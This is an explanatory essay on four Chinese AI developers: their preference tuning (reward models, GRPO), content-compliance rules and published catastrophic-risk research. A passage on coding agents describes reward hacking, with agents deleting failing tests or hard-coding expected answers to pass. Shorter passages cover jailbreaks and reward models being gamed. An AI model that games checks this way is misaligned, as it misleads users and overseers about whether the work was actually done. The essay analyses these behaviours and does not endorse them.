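# Chinese AI developers as a test of whether commercial demand produces only product alignment

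## The claim and the companies used to test it

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people want. For a company that sells a chatbot or a coding assistant, most of this work is close to ordinary product development. Engineers train the model to follow instructions, admit when it does not know something, and keep a civil tone. A smaller body of work concerns harm on a much larger scale. Researchers study whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether there might one day be a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

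Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind work on both product alignment and catastrophic risk, and publish on both. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, four of the best-known Chinese developers, train their models carefully to satisfy users and comply with Chinese content rules, but they have published little research on catastrophic risk.

Some people take this pattern as evidence for the commercial-demand claim, which holds that a developer motivated only by what customers pay for will do the alignment work that improves its products but little of the work that guards against catastrophe. Customers leave when a model is rude or unreliable, but hardly anyone cancels a subscription because the developer has published nothing on loss of control. If the claim is right, American companies do catastrophic-risk research for reasons other than sales, and commercial competition could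 erode that research.

### Why Chinese developers look like a test

The American developers are a poor test of the claim because their commercial motives are hard to separate from their founders' convictions. Since the early 2000s, a network of philosophers, researchers and donors in the United States and Britain has argued that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Several founders of DeepMind and OpenAI took that argument seriously from the start, and in 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose. When Anthropic publishes a study of deception in its own models, an outsider cannot easily tell whether customers or the founders wanted it.

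None of the four Chinese developers grew out of this movement. DeepSeek came from a hedge fund, Qwen from an e-commerce group and Zhipu from a university laboratory. Moonshot's founders were machine-learning researchers who joined the rush to start AI companies after ChatGPT.

Yet all four sell much the same products as their American rivals. When Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it said the model performed close to the level of Fable, then Anthropic's frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents working in a command line, against 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These figures, reported in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot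 AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, come from Moonshot, so they are better evidence of which market the company is aiming at than of which company leads it.

The prices differ much more. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* reported that a million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) cost $1.19 at peak hours from DeepSeek's October model and $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The article also quotes the economist Liu Gang, who says users of such models care about "productivity, affordability, and reliability". These three qualities fairly summarize what commercial demand rewards, and they do not include protection from catastrophic risk.

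A comparison between the two groups therefore holds the product roughly constant while the companies' origins vary. If demand alone were enough to produce catastrophic-risk research, it should produce some in Hangzhou and Beijing as well as in San Francisco. But Chinese developers also work under different laws, and for most of their history their models have trailed the best American ones. A shortage of this research at Chinese companies is therefore consistent with the commercial-demand claim, but also with other explanations.

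### The four developers

The profiles below depend partly on how each company releases its models. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download, run and modify. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief on Chinese open models, traces how this form of release "quickly took center stage" in China after ChatGPT appeared. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers can use it only through the developer's services. The difference matters for safety because a developer can watch how people use a closed model and can withdraw it, but can do neither with a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can also train it further, for instance to comply with dangerous requests.

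**DeepSeek.** Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early research. The company first took outside money in June 2026, in a round that raised about 51 billion yuan. About 20 billion of that came from Liang himself, and most of the rest came from investors such as the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state AI fund. A second round that autumn raised 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan, or roughly $90 billion. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that most outside investors received no voting rights and that DeepSeek was planning a stock-market listing. Its main products are a chatbot, available on the web and as an app, and a paid API through which other companies' software calls the model.

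DeepSeek's current model is V4.1-Flash, which it released with open weights in September 2026 and updated on 17 October. DeepSeek (2026) judged this relatively small model better than its larger V4-Pro and began sending V4-Pro customers to it until a V4.1-Pro is ready. V4.1-Flash was still handling large-scale user traffic on 1 December, according to IT之家's *国产算力换挡提速*.

**Qwen** is both a family of models and the team that builds them at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group. Alibaba released the first Qwen model in 2023 and funds the work from its own business. The current flagship, Qwen4-Max, dates from 16 November 2026. Customers can use it through QwenCloud, a pay-as-you-go API. PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) lists other services that offer it, such as QwenWork, Qoder and QwenStudio.

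Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed. Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was the first model in the top "Max" tier with downloadable weights, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, so the top tier was open for only one generation. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presented the closed release as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen's reputation for openness rests mostly on its smaller models. Alibaba has promised smaller open Qwen4 models "soon" but has not given sizes, a licence or a date, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*.

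**Zhipu (Z.ai).** Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019. Venture investors, large internet companies and state-backed funds financed its growth, and its shares now trade in Hong Kong. Its international brand is Z.ai (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026). According to マイナビニュース's *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化* (2026), the company announced its current flagship, GLM-5.4, on 23 November 2026. The same article reported that Z.ai sells access through a subscription for programmers (the GLM Coding Plan), a programming environment called ZCode and a chat service, and that it will publish the weights once it has completed safety measures.

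Z.ai has given no date for that release. It published the weights of the previous model, GLM-5.3, about two weeks after launch, with a new condition that model-hosting providers with revenue above $10 billion go through a security review. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* gives safety as the official reason for the delay but suggests a commercial one, since customers who cannot download a model have to pay for a subscription. The release decision alone does not show whether the motive was safety, revenue or both.

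Yang Zhilin, a machine-learning researcher, founded **Moonshot AI** in Beijing in 2023 with two colleagues. Its investors include Alibaba and Tencent. Its Kimi products are a chatbot, an assistant for office work (Kimi Work), a coding agent (Kimi Code) and an API. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion, passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in August 2026 and may list in Hong Kong early in 2027. Moonshot introduced its current model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as an open-weight model on 24 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November.

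### Three kinds of work

Whether these companies neglect catastrophic risk depends on what one counts as work on it. Three terms need exact meanings.

*Product alignment* is work that makes a model more useful, pleasant or acceptable to the people who use or buy it. Moonshot's effort to stop Kimi from inventing answers is an example. According to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company reported that the error rate on one test of invented answers fell from 23.4 per cent in K3 to 8.3 per cent in K3.1 Pro.

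*Content compliance* is the training, filtering and testing a developer does to make a model's output meet legal rules on permitted content. This takes a lot of work in China. In *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Chinese regulators built their early AI rules around control of information rather than the safety and ethical concerns being discussed in the West at the time.

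*Catastrophic-risk research* is published work on preventing large-scale harm from misuse of AI or from loss of control over it. It includes interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations), oversight (methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check) and dangerous-capability testing (measuring, for example, whether a model could help an untrained person make a pathogen).

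Product alignment is defined by who benefits, content compliance by which rules the work serves, and catastrophic-risk research by the harm in question and whether the work is published. Because these criteria differ, one project can fall under two headings or all three. The publication requirement also means that a company that tests its models for dangerous capabilities but keeps the results private looks the same as one that never ran the tests. The requirement is hard to avoid because outsiders can count only what they can see, but a low count shows only a lack of published research, not how much research the company does internally.

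### Four borderline cases

A developer can teach a chatbot to refuse to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen by collecting harmful requests, pairing them with suitable refusals and training the model on the pairs. This reduces the chance of a catastrophe, if only slightly. It also spares the company a scandal and may help it satisfy a regulator. Such training is product alignment, and also content compliance where the law requires it. It becomes catastrophic-risk research when the developer publishes something about the danger itself, such as a measurement of how much help the model could give after someone removes the refusals. For open-weight models, that measurement matters more than the refusal rate.

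Moonshot supplied a harder version of this case in October. It removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and from its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Mint reported that the model scored 81 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. Few buyers would pay extra for a model that is worse at something, so the work is hard to classify as product alignment. Its stated aim was to limit misuse, it targeted the model's capability as well as its refusals, and Moonshot published the result. By the definition above, it belongs with catastrophic-risk research. The research is thin, though, because it consists of two scores on an in-house test that nobody outside the company has checked, and the model kept most of the capability.

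Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Defences against them mostly work the same way whatever the subject, so a filter that catches disguised requests can help enforce a ban on political speech as well as a ban on instructions for nerve agents. Classifying a defence therefore depends on which prompts the developer tested it on, rather than on the method. A paper that reports only on politically sensitive prompts describes content compliance, while one that reports on weapons prompts arguably counts as catastrophic-risk research. Many test sets mix both kinds of prompt with insults, fraud and self-harm, which makes any single label partly arbitrary.

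Commercial and safety interests overlap most in coding agents. Developers often train these agents by rewarding them when their code passes a set of automatic tests. An agent can earn that reward by writing correct code, but it can also delete a failing test or write a program that only returns the expected answers. Earning the reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all sell coding tools, so they have a commercial reason to prevent it, since a customer who receives such code has bought a faulty product. Researchers who worry about loss of control study the same behaviour because a system that pursues its score at the expense of its instructions would be dangerous if it were more capable and could act on more systems. Tightening the tests to stop the agent from cheating is product alignment. This work can share most of its code and data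 with catastrophic-risk research, such as a published study of whether a model that learns to cheat on tests goes on to deceive people in other settings.

Interpretability raises the opposite difficulty, because it sounds like safety research but may be used for something else. Z.ai acknowledges that GLM-5.4 tends to reason for too long. If its engineers traced this fault to some internal pattern of activity and corrected it there (a hypothetical example, not something Z.ai has reported), customers would get faster answers, but the engineers would not have studied catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic-risk research includes interpretability only as a means of preventing large-scale harm, so a strict reading would exclude this debugging. The argument for including it is that tools for finding a harmless fault may later help someone find a dangerous one.

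The most workable rule is to sort published work by the harm it names or tests for, regardless of its method or motive. Motives are hard to observe from outside, and the same method can easily serve different purposes. A publication that addresses two kinds of harm should count under both.

### How the count changes the gap

A company could do all four things as routine engineering and publish none of it. It would have a respectable record if every activity that lowers catastrophic risk counted, but no record under the stricter rule.

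The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies twice a year. In the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, "Current Harms" covers safety benchmark scores, privacy, watermarking and the protection of safeguards against later retraining, among other things. "Risk Assessment" covers dangerous-capability tests and outside review. "Existential Safety" covers plans for controlling very advanced systems and technical safety research.

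| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Harms | B- | C | C | D- | C- | C- | D- |
| Risk Assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | F |
| Existential Safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba score a third of a letter grade below OpenAI and Google DeepMind on Current Harms, and well above Meta. On Risk Assessment they get an F, while the three leaders get a C+. In US grade points, the gap between Google DeepMind and Z.ai is 0.3 on Current Harms and 2.3 on Risk Assessment. The gap on Existential Safety falls between these two, mainly because the leaders also score poorly there.

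Part of the gap depends on how the Institute categorizes some work. It counts protecting a model's safeguards against retraining under Current Harms, although this protection directly affects whether someone could use a downloaded model to help make weapons. The reviewers also credited Z.ai with "some proactive safety research built into products", which could describe either product alignment or catastrophic-risk research. A more generous classification could narrow the gap but would not close it, because the failing grades in Risk Assessment concern tests and outside reviews for which the panel found little evidence.

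The grades average the judgments of seven reviewers who chose their own weights. They use evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before any of the four companies had released its current model. They do not cover Moonshot. Among the Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the Institute's survey, so the grades for Alibaba and DeepSeek may partly reflect how little those companies disclose.

### Four candidate explanations

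Some gap remains on any reasonable count, and at least four explanations could account for it. The commercial explanation is that these companies do the alignment work their customers pay for, and customers do not pay for research on catastrophe. The regulatory explanation is that developers put their effort where the law directs it, which in China has mainly been towards content. The cultural explanation is that concern about AI catastrophe grew up in particular circles in the United States and Britain, and the founders and staff of Chinese companies had less contact with those circles. The fourth explanation is that developers whose models trail the most capable ones encounter dangerous capabilities later, and so have less reason to study them in advance.

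## How the developers train models to satisfy users

After its first phase of training, a language model is of little use to a customer. It has learned to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions of the same kind. Developers call everything they do after this phase post-training. Preference tuning is the part of post-training that relies on people or other models to judge which answers are better.

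All four Chinese companies use preference tuning, the most direct way to make a model please its users. If the commercial-demand claim is right, we would expect them to use it heavily. We can check this against their technical reports, though much better for DeepSeek than for the other three.

### From example answers to a reward model

OpenAI popularized the standard method with its InstructGPT models in 2022. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers collect prompts together with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. If a prompt asks for a polite email declining an invitation, training raises the probability of each token in an example of such an email. Good examples are slow to write, and the method gives the model no feedback on its own mistakes.

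The developers then collect comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a judge picks the better one. Most people can choose between two poems far more quickly than they can write one.

Engineers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The usual training loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

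$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y^{+}) - r_\phi(x, y^{-})\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y*⁺ is the answer the judge preferred, and *y*⁻ is the answer the judge rejected. *D* is the set of these comparisons, and 𝔼 is the average over them. The reward model's score for an answer is *r*, and φ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge would prefer the first answer.

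If the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the rejected one, the probability is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the rejected answer is two points ahead. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

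The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Most versions also penalize the language model for moving too far from where it started, because a reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble its training data. Without a limit like this, the language model tends to find answers that score well but that few people would like. This is also reward hacking, but the scores come from a reward model instead of software tests.

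### Group relative policy optimization

For this last step, most developers used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO requires an additional network, the value model, which estimates the reward an unfinished answer will earn, so that training can favour answers that beat the estimate. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a small mathematics model, the value model is typically about as large as the language model itself, and it is hard to train because the reward usually arrives only at the last token.

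Their replacement is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. The model writes a group of *G* answers, and a reward model or a fixed rule gives each one a score *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the group. This quantity is the answer's advantage, *A*ᵢ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

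Suppose a model gives four answers to an arithmetic question, and each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0. If the scores are 1, 0, 0, 1, their mean is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5. Every score is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. Training then makes the tokens of the first and fourth answers more likely and those of the second and third less likely. If all four answers had been right, every score would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

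The algorithm adjusts the model to maximize the following quantity, averaged over questions and over the answers in each group:

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of answer *i* under the updated model, π, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The clipping term limits how much changing that ratio can increase the objective in a single update. With ε at 0.2, for example, making an answer with a positive advantage more likely stops increasing the objective once the answer is 1.2 times as likely as before. *D*ᴋʟ measures how far the updated model has moved from a reference model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

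DeepSeek's researchers noted that this comparison within a group suits reward models, which are also trained on comparisons of answers to the same question. After GRPO training on about 144,000 questions, their model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

GRPO's main advantage over PPO seems to be that it needs fewer computing resources. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a later test on MATH in which PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its default setting but nearly matched it after tuning. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO uses less memory because it holds only the current model and the reference model, while PPO also has to hold a value model.

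The GRPO formula works with scores from any source, including users' preferences and a compiler that runs a program and checks the output. A company's use of GRPO is therefore not evidence that it does much preference tuning.

### Changes to the method since 2024

DeepSeek loosened GRPO's limits as its models began to reason at length. For the 2024 mathematics model, the researchers sampled 64 answers of at most 1,024 tokens to each question and set β at 0.04. For R1, the reasoning model released in January 2025, they sampled 16 answers of up to 32,768 tokens and cut β to 0.001. They also set ε at 10 in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. The resulting lower limit of −9 has no effect, since a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, and the upper limit lets an answer become eleven times as likely before it applies. Every 400 steps they replaced the reference model with the latest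 version of R1, because a model may need to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps.

Other researchers have objected to the division by the standard deviation. With sixteen answers of which one is wrong, the standard deviation is only 0.24, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −3.9. The division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues proposed dropping both this division and the original formula's division by answer length. Dividing by length makes the penalty per token smaller when a wrong answer is longer.

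In 2025, a ByteDance and Tsinghua team published DAPO, a variant that discards groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, since they give the model nothing to learn from. That same year, Alibaba's Qwen team introduced group sequence policy optimization, which applies the clipping to whole answers instead of single tokens, and reported that this made training its large models more stable.

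### DeepSeek's recipe, from R1 to V4

R1 began as an experiment without preference tuning. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero only on tasks that a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers and for following the right format. Its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But R1-Zero was unpleasant to use because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English mid-answer.

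Much of the later work on R1 went into fixing this. The researchers had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, used a language model to produce more examples in that style, and had people check the results. They called the motive "primarily product-driven". They explained that users find reasoning more engaging when the model writes "I", but conceded that this may also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

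DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language, equal to the share of words that are in the language the user expects. In a trial on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek used the reward despite this loss because people prefer output they can read.

Preference tuning in the strict sense came at the end and used two reward models. To train the one for helpfulness, the researchers collected 66,000 pairs of answers to prompts from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomized, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers so that the reward model would not learn to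 prefer long ones.

The company trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under company guidelines, which also have to satisfy Chinese content rules. The safety model scores answers one at a time and evaluates the reasoning as well as the final answer, whereas the helpfulness model evaluates only the final answer.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the report published in Nature, gives scores for each stage of the work. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model as a judge to approximate users' preferences. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and Codeforces is a programming contest site. The R1-Zero column is for a separate model, and the other columns show R1 at successive stages of its training.

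| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After reasoning training | After 800,000 mixed examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |

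Reasoning training did little to improve results on the two preference benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and the Arena-Hard score fell. The final stage, which included the reward models, added 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on Arena-Hard. A company apparently cannot rely on reasoning training to make users like its model.

These gains should be discounted somewhat. DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs with a prompt in Arena-Hard's own format, so R1 was in effect trained on judgments similar to the benchmark's. The final stage also included a lot of ordinary reasoning training, which probably explains the 283-point rise on Codeforces. But human votes support the general picture. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with models from OpenAI and Google in January 2025, in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

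DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its last round of reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained for longer against the helpfulness reward model, the scores it gave kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. For the same reason, they had already decided not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

By 2026 DeepSeek had replaced much of this procedure. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trains separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other domains, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO for each. It then combines more than ten of these specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. The combined model writes an answer, the specialists supply their probabilities for each next token, and training moves the combined model's probabilities towards theirs. This step replaced the mixed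 reinforcement learning at the end of the earlier recipe.

The company also dropped reward models that output a single number. For tasks without a checkable answer, V4 now grades its own answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and explains its reasoning. Reinforcement learning improves its answering and grading together. According to the report, the method needs only a "minimal set" of human annotations. This saves labour, but a model that judges its own work may miss the same problems when grading that it missed when writing, and the report's claim of "highly robust scoring" comes from the company that built the grader.

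DeepSeek still measures closely whether users will like the result. It built private tests around the main uses of its chatbot and API because it found that public benchmarks often don't reflect what users experience. One of these uses is writing in Chinese, where V4-Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.7 per cent of comparisons on everyday tasks and lost in 34.1 per cent. DeepSeek attributes this to Gemini's stylistic habits, which sometimes overrode what the user had asked for. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still did better than V4-Pro on the hardest prompts.

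### Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai

Moonshot adopted rubric-based self-judging before DeepSeek did. Its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes two sources of reward. For tasks such as mathematics and coding, programs check the answers. For open-ended requests, K2 writes several answers and then compares them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics cover general qualities such as clarity and conversational fluency, while others block known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question. Human annotators wrote more rubrics for particular kinds of task.

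A critic of this kind could develop biases, so Moonshot keeps training it on tasks with checkable answers. The company acknowledged that the rubrics may still favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. This is as much a product fault as a safety problem. Moonshot's later work on invented answers in K3.1 Pro concerned a closely related problem.

Like GRPO, K2's training algorithm compares each score with the mean of the group, but unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation.

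Alibaba uses several methods to score Qwen3's responses during training. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a general reinforcement learning stage that covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. Fixed rules score what a program can check, such as whether an answer has the required format. A model can compare a response with a reference answer if there is one. Otherwise, a reward model trained on human preference data gives the response a single score, much as in the standard recipe. The tasks are close to what business customers need. For instance, Alibaba trains Qwen3 to call software tools over several turns and to answer from retrieved documents without inventing facts.

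The team used a similar mixture for a later model that also handles images, and much of this training resembles quality control in other industries. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes rewards for reading documents, captioning pictures and telling the time from a clock face. Some faults were too rare for general training to correct efficiently, so the team built a separate dataset to provoke them often and penalized the model each time they appeared.

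Z.ai has the longest published history of preference tuning of the four. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou et al., 2024) describes its early methods. Human annotators compared answers, and Z.ai trained a reward model on their choices, then used it for reinforcement learning. Z.ai had to correct the reward model's bias towards long answers, as DeepSeek later did. On Chinese-language tasks, the tuned model won on average 15 per cent more comparisons than the version with only supervised training.

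Preference tuning was the whole subject of that paper, but in *GLM-5* (2026) it has become one part of a much larger system. Z.ai's training software, slime, runs reinforcement learning for reasoning, general use and agents, as well as on-policy distillation. The report's subtitle, "from Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering", shows where the company sees its market.

### How heavy is the preference tuning?

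The best figures on the effort are for R1. After R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained the model on 804,745 supervised examples. About 178,000 of these, or 22 per cent, were general examples such as creative writing, role-play and factual questions, while 75 per cent were mathematics and code. The general examples were also much shorter, averaging about 1,400 tokens against 6,100 for mathematics and 7,400 for code. Multiplying the counts by the average lengths puts the general examples at only about 6 per cent of the tokens.

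The mix looks different in reinforcement learning, where DeepSeek listed 66,000 prompts for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness, together just under half of all the prompts. But DeepSeek used no preference rewards in the first reinforcement learning stage and added them only in the last quarter of the second, so they made up a smaller share of the training than the prompt counts suggest.

DeepSeek's figures give a rough ceiling on the cost of preference tuning. Training R1 took about 41,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800 chips, but the table doesn't list preference tuning separately. If every step of reinforcement learning took the same amount of time, the final 400 steps used at most about 10,000 of those hours, worth roughly $20,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. R1-Zero, which was trained without preference rewards, took 101,000 hours. The estimate excludes salaries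 and annotation, which may well have cost more than the computing.

Even this sort of estimate is impossible for the later models. DeepSeek has not broken down V4's post-training by purpose, but the system it built to train and test agents gives some sense of scale. It runs hundreds of thousands of isolated software environments at once. By contrast, DeepSeek used few human annotations for V4's rubric-based grading and did not say how many. None of the four companies appears to have published how many people work on preference tuning or what share of its computing budget goes to it.

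On this evidence, DeepSeek's preference tuning, in the strict sense, was careful rather than heavy. The company shuffled the order of answers, balanced their lengths and accepted slightly worse code to make R1 easier to read. Preference tuning's small share of the training does not mean that DeepSeek had little interest in users, because the final stage of R1's training produced large gains on preference benchmarks in few steps, and running it for longer made the model worse at other things.

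Training on code and agents is largely product work, because a programmer who pays for a coding agent cares more about whether the code runs than about the tone of the reply. The definition of product alignment allows this training to count as an effort to satisfy customers, and if it is counted, most of the post-training at these companies plausibly serves demand. But a laboratory interested only in building the most capable model would also train hard on mathematics, code and agents. The clearest signs of commercial demand are therefore the choices that capability alone would not justify, such as R1's single-language reward and the private tests of Chinese prose.

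## How Chinese content rules shape the models

DeepSeek's safety labels for R1 had to satisfy Chinese rules that range from a short government regulation to a technical standard with numerical pass marks. Outsiders can read in some detail how the tests work, but they rarely see a company's results.

### From regulation to public launch

China's main regulation on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator) and six other government bodies brought it into force on 15 August 2023. It does not apply to research that stays out of public use or to a chatbot that only the developer's own staff use.

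Once the company opens the chatbot to the public, through an app or an API, it becomes a "provider" and is legally responsible for what the model produces. Article 4 requires it to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The article also covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy.

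Article 17 requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. This category is broad enough to include general chatbots. The lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that a March 2022 regulation, which predates ChatGPT, already imposed a similar duty on companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway opinion.

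TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) contains the first detailed instructions for assessing a generative model. TC260 is the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. A company can assess itself or hire an outside firm. The assessor records whether the service conforms to each provision and attaches evidence. If the company assesses itself, its legal representative and the people in charge of the safety and legal reviews sign the report. A company that falls short on a provision has to explain why and, if its measures so far have failed, describe how it plans to comply.

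The company files through its local cyberspace office, and the national regulator completes the filing. After launch, the company must display the model's name and filing number. If it later finds illegal output, Article 14 requires it to stop generating the content, remove it, and report the matter to the authorities. It must also correct the model through further training or similar means, so blocking one offending phrase may not be enough. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

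Foreign companies such as Apple face the same process. Apple received approval for Apple Intelligence on iPhones in July 2026 and registered the service for tablets and laptops in November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters report that Apple had trained a language model specifically for China with Alibaba's support. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) describes a new page where developers can submit compliance declarations for apps they distribute in mainland China.

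### What is in force in late 2026

The regulator confirmed in a November notice that the Interim Measures remain the legal basis for filing. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps or functions that call an already filed model had registered locally.

The number of filed services was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so it grew by two-thirds in ten months. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) states that these totals do not give the number of Chinese models or developers.

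The technical instructions have changed more than the law. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China (2025) issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology*. It is based on TC260-003 and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies are not legally required to follow. But the standard is meant to support filing and testing, so a company that ignored it would probably have a harder time with the regulator. The standard's American translators thought it unclear whether its stricter parts were enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

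Alibaba Cloud helped draft both TC260-003 and the national standard, Zhipu helped draft only the first, and DeepSeek only the second. Moonshot is not listed as a drafter of either. The three companies may have helped set the pass marks at levels they could already reach, though the published texts contain no record of the negotiations.

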